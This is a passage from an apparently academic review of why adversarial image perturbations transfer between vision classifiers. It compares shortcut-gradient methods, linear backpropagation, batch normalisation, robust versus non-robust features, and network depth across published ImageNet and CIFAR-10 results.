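Among ResNets, the number of shortcuts makes little difference to how well an ordinary attack transfers. After ten steps, adversarial images made using ResNet-18, which has 8 shortcuts, fooled Inception-v3 23.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 23.0 per cent for ResNet-101, which has 33 shortcuts, and 26.6 per cent for ResNet-152, which has 50. Images made using DenseNets transferred better, at 31 to 36 per cent, but DenseNets differ from ResNets in more than the number of connections.

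### A conflicting single-step result

Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that SGM made single-step attacks slightly worse. They attacked ResNet-50 and tested the images on five other ImageNet networks. With a step of 12.8 grey levels, the average success rate was 36.1 per cent for FGSM and 33.1 per cent for SGM. SGM's average was also about three points lower at 7.7 and 25.5 grey levels, and it fooled ResNet-50 itself less often.

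The step sizes are unlikely to be the cause, because they lie on either side of the 16 grey levels used in the earlier tests. The choice of γ is a more likely cause. SGM turns into FGSM as γ approaches 1, so SGM with a well-chosen γ should hardly ever do three points worse than FGSM. Guo and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the one that worked best for their many-step attack. If they kept that value for the single-step attack, it was probably too small, since Wu, Wang and colleagues used 0.2 for many steps on ResNets but 0.5 for one.

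The two groups agree that SGM helps when the attack takes many steps. At the same limit of 12.8 grey levels, it raised Guo and colleagues' average from 38.6 to 52.1 per cent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that researchers often test such methods on few networks and add them only to a basic iterative attack, so the gain might disappear with a stronger one. SGM's gain shrank but did not disappear in Wang, Mo and colleagues' tests from ResNet-50 to SENet-154, where it added 20 points to a basic attack and 8 to 15 points to four stronger ones.

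### Short paths without shortcuts

Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but its branches differ in length. Wang, Mo and colleagues extended SGM to it by multiplying the gradient by γ at every convolution. In a module whose branches contain one, one, two and three convolutions, this multiplies the four parts of the gradient by γ, γ, γ² and γ³. The attack uses only the gradient's signs, so the common factor of γ has no effect, and the relative weights are 1, 1, γ and γ².

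With γ = 0.6 and ten steps, this change improved transfer to targets with and without shortcuts:

| Target | Ordinary attack from Inception-v3 | With SGM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 29.7 | 45.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 13.8 | 20.8 |
| DenseNet-201 | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 29.6 | 44.9 |

The method therefore needs short paths, and shortcuts are only one way to provide them. It might also improve GoogLeNet as a source model, because GoogLeNet's branches differ in length, but these experiments did not include it. Attacks generated on VGG would not change, because all of VGG's paths have the same length, so γ would scale the whole gradient by one number and leave every sign the same.

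The path-length account does not consistently explain differences between networks. Under this account, VGG should be the worst source of transferable attacks because it has only long paths. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found this for VGG with batch normalisation, but Su and colleagues found that VGG was the best source.

Whether a network has a skip path also depends partly on how one writes its equations. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, split the kernel k of an ordinary convolution into a fixed part I and a remainder k − I. The two parts add up to the original convolution, so the network's predictions stay the same. On the way back, the attacker keeps the gradient through I and shrinks the gradient through k − I, which creates a skip path in a layer built without one. (Here I simply sums the input channels, so it is not an exact copy.)

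Xu and colleagues combined this with similar changes to ReLUs and residual blocks, and searched for the best weight for each path. With ResNet-152 as the source, their iterative attack fooled Inception-v3 83.8 per cent of the time, against 53.2 per cent for SGM. They chose the weights by testing single-step images on VGG-19, so their attack used information from a second network, which SGM with a fixed γ does not need.

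### How gradients change with depth

Shortcuts might also help by making the gradient steadier from one image to the next. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studies the correlation between a network's gradients at two different inputs. Its proofs cover untrained, fully connected ReLU networks with N units in each layer and random weights of variance 2/N.

They assume that each input activates half of the units in a layer and that both inputs activate the same quarter. The correlation then follows from counting active paths:

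1. In a plain network, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by N · (2/N) · ½ = 1.
2. The covariance between the gradients at the two inputs depends only on units that both activate, so each layer multiplies it by N · (2/N) · ¼ = ½. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L.
3. A shortcut adds 1 to both factors, which become 2 and 3/2. The correlation is then (3/4)^L.
4. Batch normalisation rescales the modules so that the variance grows steadily instead of doubling at every block. The correlation now falls only as about 1/(β√L), where β is a number that scales each module's output.

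In a deep plain network, the gradient resembles white noise as the input changes. After 16 layers, the correlation between gradients at different inputs is about 0.00002 in the plain network, 0.01 with shortcuts, and roughly 0.25 with shortcuts, batch normalisation and β = 1.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same tendency in untrained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They compared networks of 2 to 50 layers and found that, as depth increased, gradients lost their structure much faster in networks without shortcuts. They also chose starting weights that make a ReLU network behave linearly at first. With these weights, plain networks of up to 198 layers trained about as well as ResNets, which suggests that noisy gradients are a large part of why deep plain networks are hard to train.

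The theory suggests that a residual network should be a better source for transfer attacks than an equally deep plain one, because less of its gradient is noise. This inference is weak, because the theory concerns correlations between one network's gradients at two inputs, whereas transfer depends on two networks' gradients at the same input. Before training, two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients whether or not they have shortcuts, so any agreement must come from training. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect gradients to become less noisy as training proceeds.

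Measurements on trained networks do not match the simple version of the prediction. When Jiang and Chen added noise of one grey level, VGG-16's gradient changed less than DenseNet-121's, and ResNet-50's changed most. Shortcuts evidently do not make ResNet-50's gradient steadier than VGG-16's, but they may not be the cause of the extra noise, because VGG-16 is also much shallower than the other two networks.

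Batch normalisation may be relevant to the disagreement over VGG. The assumption about shared active units holds, on average, in networks that use it. Without batch normalisation, many units in deep plain networks are active for all inputs or for none, and a unit that is always active is linear. The original VGG could therefore have a less noisy gradient than the batch-normalised version, at least before training.

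### Ignoring ReLUs on the way back

Inactive ReLUs have a derivative of 0, so they block the gradient along many of a network's paths. Guo and colleagues tested whether unblocking these paths improves transfer, as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation would suggest. They took a batch-normalised VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and removed the ReLUs from its last two groups of convolutions. They also tried linear backpropagation (LinBP), which keeps those ReLUs in the forward pass but treats their derivative as 1 in the backward pass.

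The table gives the percentage of images misclassified after a single step of 7.7 grey levels. Wide ResNet and ResNeXt are variants of ResNet.

| Gradient used | VGG-19 itself | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7 | 39.5 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| ReLUs removed, no retraining | 45.0 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| ReLUs removed, best point in retraining | 82.3 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 55.5 |
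| LinBP | 92.5 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 55.8 |

Removing the ReLUs without retraining weakened the attack, because the altered network classified poorly and its gradient no longer resembled the targets'. After retraining, the more linear network was a better source than the original, as was a network trained from scratch without those ReLUs. These results are direct evidence for the linear explanation because they came from changing the network itself, not only the backward pass. LinBP did at least as well without retraining.

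Ignoring ReLUs in a ResNet makes the gradient through the modules larger, so it could outweigh the gradient through the shortcuts. Guo and colleagues therefore scale the module gradient back to its original size. A block's derivative changes from 1 + W₁MW₂ to 1 + αW₁W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the module's two layers, M is a matrix of ones and zeros marking the active units, and α is the scaling factor.

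On ImageNet, the single-step gain was much smaller. Using LinBP in the last eight blocks of ResNet-50 raised average transfer by 2.4 points at 7.7 grey levels, 3.4 at 12.8 and 4.4 at 25.5. With many steps at 12.8 grey levels, the average nearly doubled, from 38.6 to 75.5 per cent. Blocked ReLU paths therefore seem to limit iterative attacks from ResNet-50 far more than FGSM.

The linear explanation is right that a more linear gradient transfers better, but the best gradient for transfer is not that of a fully linear network. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) compared LinBP with BPA, which changes the ReLU derivatives less drastically. In many-step attacks from ResNet-50, the average success rate against six ordinary networks was 22.2 per cent with the true derivatives, 37.6 with LinBP and 39.7 with BPA. Softening the derivative's abrupt switch between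 0 and 1 therefore helped slightly more than removing it.

### Removing shortcuts and retraining

SGM, LinBP and the path search all alter the backward pass of a trained network. They show that some paths carry a more transferable signal than others, but they cannot show that building a network with shortcuts makes it a better source, because the same network trained without shortcuts would have different weights and perhaps different features.

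The right test would be to remove the shortcuts, retrain the network and measure transfer. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) removes shortcuts from ResNets and DenseNets one stage at a time and retrains with unchanged settings, but it measures a different attack, which tries to reconstruct private training images from a trained network. Removing the shortcuts in the last stage cut the attack's accuracy from 88.1 to 24.5 per cent on DenseNet-121, but only from 90.8 to 80.6 per cent on ResNet-34. Shortcuts can thus change what an attacker extracts from a network, and dense ones may matter more, but reconstructing training data is too different a task to predict FGSM transfer.

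*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also compares networks with and without residual connections, and finds that the connections improve robustness in a type of network that refines its internal values over several iterations. This result concerns how easily a network is fooled, not how well attacks computed from its gradient fool other networks.

The closest existing comparison of transfer with and without shortcuts is between Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, which the same team designed to need similar amounts of computation. Only Inception-ResNet-v2 has shortcuts. In Tramèr and colleagues' single-step tests, adversarial images generated on the two networks fooled Inception-v3 about equally often, so the shortcuts brought no visible advantage. However, the two networks differ in other details, and Inception-v3 may resemble one more than the other.

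Differences in training complicate any comparison of public networks. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources produced more transferable images than ordinarily trained ones, whether the source and target were convolutional networks or vision transformers. Transfer rates varied with architecture, but the advantage from adversarial training was stable. When two networks differ in both layout and training, their images may therefore transfer differently for reasons unrelated to their shortcuts.

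The plain and residual 34-layer networks from He and colleagues would make a better pair, since they differ architecturally only in the shortcuts. However, their accuracy differs by 3.5 points, which could also affect transfer. Balduzzi and colleagues' linear starting weights might close that gap, as they did on CIFAR-10. FGSM images from the two equally accurate networks could then be tested on the same targets. No paper appears to report such a test, including those from 2025 and 2026.

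## Batch normalisation and the features networks rely on

A network's gradient depends on its layout and on which patterns it learned to use during training. An attack transfers only if it disturbs patterns that the target also uses. Batch normalisation appears to make networks rely on more fragile patterns. The VGG networks in one study had batch normalisation and those in others did not, which accounts for much of the disagreement over whether VGG is a good source of transferable attacks.

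### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

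E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this stricter test. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 1. The worst-case average is −0.7, so the feature now predicts the wrong class. A feature that averages 0.9 and can fall by only 0.2 is robust. Ordinary training favours useful features, whether or not they are robust.

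On this view, attacks transfer because networks trained on the same data learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses these features misleads every network that relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found in pairs of MNIST networks correspond to such features.

### Training on mislabelled images

To show that perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They used a many-step attack to make an ordinary ResNet-50 assign each CIFAR-10 training image to the next class on the list, then relabelled the image as that class. The cat pictures, for example, still look like cats but have the label "deer". A new network trained on these images then classified ordinary test images.

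The new network classified 43.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. If it had learned only from what people can see, it would have learned the shifted labels, calling cats deer, and got almost every image wrong. It gave the shifted label to only 16.2 per cent of images. When the attack targeted a random class instead of the next one, accuracy rose to 63.3 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4 per cent with the next class as the target and 87.9 per cent with a random one.

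The random version is weaker evidence because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features of its target class. In the shifted version, relying on robust features leads to the wrong answer, so these features cannot explain the 43.7 per cent accuracy. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network as a control, accuracy with shifted labels fell to 5.8 per cent, and 65.5 per cent of test images received the shifted label.

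They also ran the reverse experiment, making training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4 per cent of normal test images correctly, and 48.2 per cent after an attack of Euclidean length 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). A network trained in the ordinary way on the original images classified 95.3 per cent correctly without the attack and 4.5 per cent with it.

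### A ResNet-50's features in other architectures

If shared non-robust features cause transfer, the architectures that learn a ResNet-50's features best should also be the easiest to fool with its adversarial images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50 and measuring their accuracy on ordinary test images. They then trained the same architectures normally and attacked them with the ResNet-50's adversarial images. The architectures that had learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often. The same pattern appeared when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

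This result supports the theory, but it comes from only five architectures and one source. Some architectures may also learn better from any unusual dataset, which would raise their accuracy for reasons unrelated to the ResNet-50. Because the experiment varied only the target, it does not show why one network is a better source than another.

Attacks can still transfer in only one direction between networks that share features. Suppose that network S relies equally on fur texture and ear shape, that network T relies only on fur texture, and that the two features occupy different pixels. FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, so S's step disturbs both features, including the only one T uses. T's step disturbs only the texture, so S can still use ear shape. In this simplified case, the network that relies on more features is both the better source and the harder target.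 GoogLeNet in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the VGG networks in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' were weak sources and easy targets, which would be expected if they relied on fewer features than the ResNets.

### What batch normalisation does to robustness

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) compares networks of the same design with and without batch normalisation. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy in per cent, first without normalisation and then with it. Both attacks take many steps and use the network's own gradient.

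| Network | Unaltered images | Attack of Euclidean length 0.25 | Attack of at most one grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59 / 73.37 | 15.55 / 6.04 | 1.79 / 0.55 |
| VGG-19 | 72.38 / 74.24 | 16.52 / 6.94 | 2.18 / 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.51 / 70.50 | 30.44 / 16.79 | 1.24 / 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.60 / 76.54 | 28.00 / 19.50 | 2.17 / 0.53 |

Batch normalisation made every network more accurate on unaltered images but also easier to fool. The Euclidean attack is very weak, because a change of length 0.25 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values alters each by about 0.16 grey levels. Under this attack, VGG-16 kept 22 per cent of its original accuracy without batch normalisation and 8 per cent with it.

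Higher accuracy alone does not explain the loss of robustness. Benz and colleagues also tried layer normalisation, which averages over the channels of a single image instead of over a batch. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 71.08 per cent, but its accuracy under the weaker attack fell from 28.00 to 17.38 per cent.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 suggest that batch normalisation makes a network depend more on non-robust features. When only non-robust features predicted the labels, the network with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 passes through the data, while the one without it never did better than guessing. In another dataset, each image's robust features pointed to one class and its non-robust features to another. The network with batch normalisation first followed the robust features, on about 80 per cent of test images at its peak, and then switched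 to relying mainly on the non-robust ones. The network without it followed the robust features throughout.

These datasets are artificial, and a network that fails to learn from one may just be hard to train. Networks without normalisation also have fragile features on ordinary photographs, since a change of one grey level cuts VGG-16's accuracy to below 2 per cent.

### Local linearity

Benz and colleagues wanted a measure of how robust a network's features are that did not also depend on its accuracy. They chose local input gradient similarity (LIGS), the average cosine similarity between the input gradients before and after a small random change ν:

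LIGS = E[cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + ν))]

A LIGS of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction, so the network is locally linear in that sense. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered a ResNet-18's LIGS throughout training, whether ν was Gaussian noise, uniform noise or an adversarial perturbation. With adversarial training, LIGS stayed close to 1 and batch normalisation made no difference. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards a high LIGS made a network considerably more robust, with little effect on its accuracy.

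Other design choices mattered much less. Width and depth changed LIGS only slightly. Removing the shortcuts from a ResNet-20 made almost no difference, and removing them from a ResNet-56 mattered early in training but very little by the end. If shortcuts improve a source network, it is probably not by giving it a steadier gradient.

LIGS measures how steady the gradient is, but a steady gradient does not guarantee robust features. A two-class logistic regression has a LIGS of exactly 1 because its gradient always lies along the same weights. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression misclassified 99 per cent of digits after a single-step attack, because its weights were large enough for small changes to the input to add up.

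The measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that normalised networks may be weaker sources because their gradients are noisier, whatever features they use. Smoothing the gradients of the same network with and without normalisation would help separate the two explanations. If noise were the whole cause, smoothing should remove most of the difference in transfer.

### Sources with and without batch normalisation

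Benz and colleagues then used a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50, each with and without batch normalisation, as source models on ImageNet. The table gives the I-FGSM transfer rates in per cent.

| Target | VGG-19, normalised | VGG-19, without | ResNet-50, normalised | ResNet-50, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 49.5 | 65.7 | 80.1 | 94.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 58.8 | 77.6 | 73.4 | 94.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 20.1 | 32.1 | 34.2 | 72.1 |
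| ResNet-152 | 32.3 | 48.1 | 86.2 | 95.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.3 | 65.4 | 100 (own gradient) | 98.6 |
| VGG-19 | 100 (own gradient) | 98.0 | 71.6 | 87.0 |

The VGG-19 and ResNet-50 targets are apparently the normalised versions, so 98.0% and 98.6% are also transfer rates. Adversarial examples made on a network without normalisation therefore fool its normalised counterpart almost every time.

Removing normalisation improved transfer to every target in the table. When the target had a different architecture, the average gain was 16 points for attacks from VGG-19 and 20 for attacks from ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues repeated the comparison with three stronger iterative attacks. Across all four attacks, the network without normalisation was the better source in 39 of 40 comparisons between different architectures. In the exception, the rate fell from 96.9 to 95.8 per cent, both close to the maximum.

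None of these attacks was FGSM. In Wu, Zhu and colleagues' comparison, extra steps raised transfer between some pairs of networks and lowered it between others, so the size of the benefit for a single-step attack remains unknown.

### The disagreement over VGG

VGG was the best source for Liu and colleagues and for Su and colleagues, but the worst outside its own family for Wu, Zhu and colleagues. They used different releases of the network:

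| Study | VGG release | Batch normalisation in VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | VGG-16 weights published by Simonyan | No |
| Su and colleagues | VGG-16 and VGG-19 from the TensorFlow-Slim library | Probably not |
| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | VGG-13 and VGG-16 from PyTorch's torchvision library, in the "bn" versions | Yes |

Liu and colleagues link to VGG weights from one of the network's designers, and the 2014 VGG design has no batch normalisation. Su and colleagues do not state whether their VGG networks use it, but the accuracies they list (71.5 per cent for VGG-16 and 71.1 per cent for VGG-19) are closer to Benz and colleagues' figures without normalisation than to those with it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues name the normalised versions in their results table.

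All the networks in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' main comparison had batch normalisation, so it cannot by itself explain why VGG came last there. In the other two studies, VGG lacked it while the ResNets had it, which gave VGG an advantage. Benz and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate how large that advantage was. These are the average transfer rates to DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, the three targets that belong to neither source's family:

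| Source | Normalised | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 42.8 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6 | 86.9 |

As a source, VGG-19 is 20 points behind ResNet-50 when both have normalisation, which agrees with Wu, Zhu and colleagues' ranking, and 28 points behind when neither does. But a VGG-19 without normalisation is only four points behind a ResNet-50 with it, and the VGG is the better source against MobileNet-v2. Comparing an older VGG with a standard ResNet therefore hides about four fifths of the 20-point gap.

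Liu and colleagues also found that images from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 transferred about equally well with most of their attacks. With their 100-step attack, images from VGG-16 fooled the three targets common to both networks 87 per cent of the time, and images from ResNet-152 did so 86 per cent of the time. VGG-16 had a larger lead only with FGSM, and that lead could be due to chance.

Su and colleagues' result is harder to explain, because attacks made on VGG transferred clearly better than those made on any other source, for every attack method they tried. The advantage in Benz and colleagues' experiment would only bring VGG roughly level with a ResNet that uses batch normalisation. Su and colleagues also used a revised ResNet design, larger steps, and cropping or borders to match image sizes, any of which could have contributed. Batch normalisation is therefore a good explanation for most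 of the conflict, but probably not all of it.

Torchvision supplies VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation, so a direct test would be easy. It would run FGSM on both versions at the same step sizes and test the resulting adversarial images on the same target networks.

In these results, VGG-19 is well behind ResNet-50 when normalisation is the same in both networks, as the path-length explanation predicts. VGG's success in two of the studies had seemed to contradict that explanation. Other differences between the two designs could also cause this gap.

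### GoogLeNet and AlexNet

Batch normalisation cannot explain why GoogLeNet was the weakest source in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the Caffe release they used follows the original design, which lacks it. When the targets were ResNets, GoogLeNet did much worse as a source than VGG-16 and the ResNets. If lacking batch normalisation were enough to make a network a good source, GoogLeNet should have done about as well as VGG-16 and at least as well as the ResNets.

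Under the 100-step attack, GoogLeNet's images again transferred poorly, but only to ResNets. They fooled VGG-16 in 81 per cent of cases, as often as images from the best ResNet did. They fooled the three ResNets in only 63 per cent of cases, whereas the ResNets fooled one another in about 81 per cent. The ResNets may rely on features that GoogLeNet does not use, so they can still classify an image when GoogLeNet's features are disturbed. Ilyas and colleagues' method could test this by training a ResNet on mislabelled images made with GoogLeNet, and a GoogLeNet on mislabelled images made with a ResNet. No one appears to have done so.

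AlexNet, which is three years older than batch normalisation, is a second counterexample. Su and colleagues included it among their 18 networks but named only the two VGGs as clearly better sources than the rest. AlexNet's much lower accuracy may be one reason.

All three networks in Sen and Dasgupta's own-gradient tests had batch normalisation, so it cannot explain the small differences between them either. If batch normalisation affects GoogLeNet as it affects VGG and ResNet, attacks made on torchvision's GoogLeNet should transfer even less well than attacks made on the version Liu and colleagues used.

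### Do different architectures use the same features?

Researchers usually compare two networks by giving both the same images and checking whether their internal responses vary together. This can overestimate how much the networks share. In a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so the networks respond to the same images although they rely on different features.

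In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this with inverted images. They start from a photograph of one class, such as a toucan, and adjust its pixels until a network's last internal layer responds as it does to a photograph of another class, such as a cat. Only the features that this network uses need to change. The tail detector's inverted image would be a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear detector would not respond to it.

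Centred kernel alignment, which scores similarity from 0 to 1, averaged 0.67 across nine ImageNet architectures on ordinary photographs. It was much lower on inverted images, which are generated using one of the networks being compared. Ordinarily trained networks with different designs therefore seem to share fewer features than earlier comparisons suggested. The score on inverted images can also depend on which network generated them, so in principle it is better suited to explaining one-way transfer than a symmetric score.

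But the inverted measure is not fully independent of transfer. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows that inverted images from ordinary VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 networks look almost identical to the starting photographs. Each inverted image is effectively an adversarial example aimed at a particular internal response. A low similarity score then means that this kind of attack transfers poorly, which restates the problem more than it explains it. The attack also resembles a targeted one, which aims for a chosen label and is harder to transfer than the untargeted attacks in most of the experiments here.

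*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) has the same limitation. It measures the similarity of 69 architectures by how well attacks transfer between them, and finds that changing the architecture matters more than changing the starting weights or training settings. This is good evidence that design affects transfer, but it does not identify the features responsible.

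Jones and colleagues also found that architectures become more alike as adversarial training makes them more robust. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, found a similar effect on CIFAR-10. They checked whether image changes that don't alter one network's internal response also leave another's unchanged. With ordinary training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 agreed closely. After adversarial training, networks with different designs, including VGGs, also agreed closely.

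Klabunde and colleagues confirmed with four similarity measures that robust ImageNet networks have more similar internal responses. But on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they found no clear trend on ordinary images, although similarity on inverted images did rise. On ordinary images, the networks' predicted labels agreed less often as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer brought the predictions closer together. Two networks can therefore share many features but weigh them differently, so the same perturbation could mislead one and not the other.

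Robust and non-robust features may also overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that a network trained so that only non-robust features were useful still scored well above chance on images where only robust features were useful. It argues that both kinds rely on the same underlying patterns. Such an overlap could help explain why slightly robust networks make good sources.

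### Adversarial examples without shared features

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these examples adversarial bugs and measure how common they are.

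To tell bugs from features, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They then measured how much the copies' average prediction changed between the original and adversarial images, and divided that change by the typical difference in prediction between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the average prediction barely changes, so the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network. A score near 1 means that it changes about as much as if the image showed the other class.

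This score measures transfer, so Crawford and colleagues looked for a sign of bugs that does not depend on other networks. They took attacked CIFAR-10 images and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Images from an ordinary many-step attack kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time. Images designed not to transfer kept it 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent returned to the correct label. Bugs therefore seem to depend on an exact arrangement of pixels that small changes destroy.

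With small perturbations, a sizeable share of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 were bugs, meaning they did not work by changing features that networks share. Above a certain perturbation size, most attacks did change shared features. This fits the ImageNet results in which very small perturbations always fooled the source network but rarely fooled others. It also resembles Wu and Zhu's finding that part of ResNet-34's gradient led to errors that other networks did not make.

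Crawford and colleagues also question how cleanly Ilyas and colleagues separated robust from non-robust features. When they recreated the dataset of robust features, a network trained normally on it kept only 2.0 per cent accuracy under an attack of eight grey levels, compared with 61.6 per cent after adversarial training. Their score indicated that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

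The four copies were all ResNet-50s, so a high score shows only that other ResNet-50s share the feature. A GoogLeNet or a VGG might not share it. An attack could therefore count as a feature by this measure and still fail on another architecture, which is the kind of failure that makes transfer uneven. Repeating the test with copies of several architectures would show how often this happens.

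## Depth, accuracy and training

Networks that share a design can still differ as sources because of their depth, accuracy and training. Wu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the best source is a small network with high accuracy, and advised attackers against using deep ones. In two other ImageNet studies, however, attacks from the deepest ResNet transferred slightly better. Changing only the training can affect transfer more than depth or accuracy does, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from attacks with many steps.

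### The case for small, accurate sources

Wu, Zhu and colleagues attacked a batch-normalised VGG-19 with adversarial images made on a range of ImageNet source networks. They used two attacks, FGSM with a step of 15 grey levels and a 20-step attack. They plotted each source by its error rate and number of parameters, leaving out other VGGs because they are too similar to the target. The strongest sources had both a low error rate and few parameters, while those with a high error rate or many parameters did much worse. They report that other targets gave the same pattern.

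They expected accuracy to help, because accurate networks should draw similar boundaries between classes. They could not fully explain why size should hurt.

Fully connected networks with zero, two, four or eight hidden layers of 500 units each were trained on MNIST to check the effect of size. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each target network after a single step of 40 grey levels.

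| Hidden layers in source | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – | 29.8 |

The transfer rate falls by more than half from the shallowest source network to the deepest. The target's depth has little effect, since no source's rates differ by more than five points between targets.

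The top row only weakly supports the rule about accuracy. Wu, Zhu and colleagues say that all their networks exceeded 98 per cent on MNIST, but a network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier, and linear classifiers usually reach only about 92 per cent. The best source was therefore probably the least accurate network, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation better than it fits the rule. The table also omits how well each network's adversarial images worked against that same network, so the deepest network's images could have failed even there.

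The CIFAR-10 results, for a step of 10 grey levels, are less regular.

| Source | Source's accuracy | On ResNet-20 | On ResNet-44 | On ResNet-56 | On DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.4 | – | 70.4 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.7 | 65.4 | – | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.8 | 66.2 | 62.9 | – | 40.3 |

ResNet-20 is the best source on every target it shares with another network, although it is slightly less accurate than ResNet-44 and ResNet-56. Wu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge one exception to the depth pattern, which is that ResNet-56 does marginally better than ResNet-44 when ResNet-20 is the target. ResNet-56's apparent disadvantage comes mostly from one figure, its 40.3 per cent against DenseNet. With only one trained copy of each network, that figure could reflect depth, an unusual training run or even a misprint.

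### Shallow and deep networks on ImageNet

In the same study's comparison of ImageNet pairs, FGSM images from ResNet-18 fooled four shared targets 42.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33.5 per cent for images from ResNet-101. ResNet-18's lead was 12.9 points on VGG-13, 12.0 on VGG-16, 7.9 on DenseNet-121 and only 1.3 on DenseNet-161. With five steps instead of one, ResNet-101 was the better source against DenseNet-161, with a rate of 43.2 per cent compared with 35.8 per cent for ResNet-18.

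Wu, Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their ten-step attacks. Shallow sources did better against VGG-19, while deeper ones tended to do better against the much deeper SENet-154 and Inception-v3. They suspect that attacks transfer better between similar architectures. If so, the 2018 study favoured small sources by using VGG-19 as its main target.

Greater depth also seems to weaken transfer only when the source is a ResNet. DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 were almost equal as FGSM sources on four shared targets (43.1 and 42.4 per cent), although DenseNet-161 has more than three times as many parameters. Among the batch-normalised VGGs, the deeper VGG-19 beat VGG-13 by three to five points on every target outside the VGG family.

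Gradient noise may explain part of the ResNet result. In the smoothing experiment, ResNet-34's lead over ResNet-152 on three shared targets fell from 9.4 points with ordinary FGSM to 6.4 points with smoothing.

### Evidence for ResNet-152

Liu and colleagues' single-step averages show the opposite order, with attacks from deeper ResNets transferring better. The other networks averaged 22.3 per cent accuracy on adversarial images made with ResNet-152 and 27.5 per cent on those made with ResNet-50, with ResNet-101 in between. ResNet-152 was also the most accurate of the three, at 74.6 per cent against 72.5 for ResNet-50.

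On the three targets that ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 share, the advantage is four points, which could be due to chance in a test with 100 photographs. On the top-5 measure, the two sources' averages differ by only 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues' other two attacks rank the ResNets in the same order, but they were tested on the same photographs, so they add little independent support.

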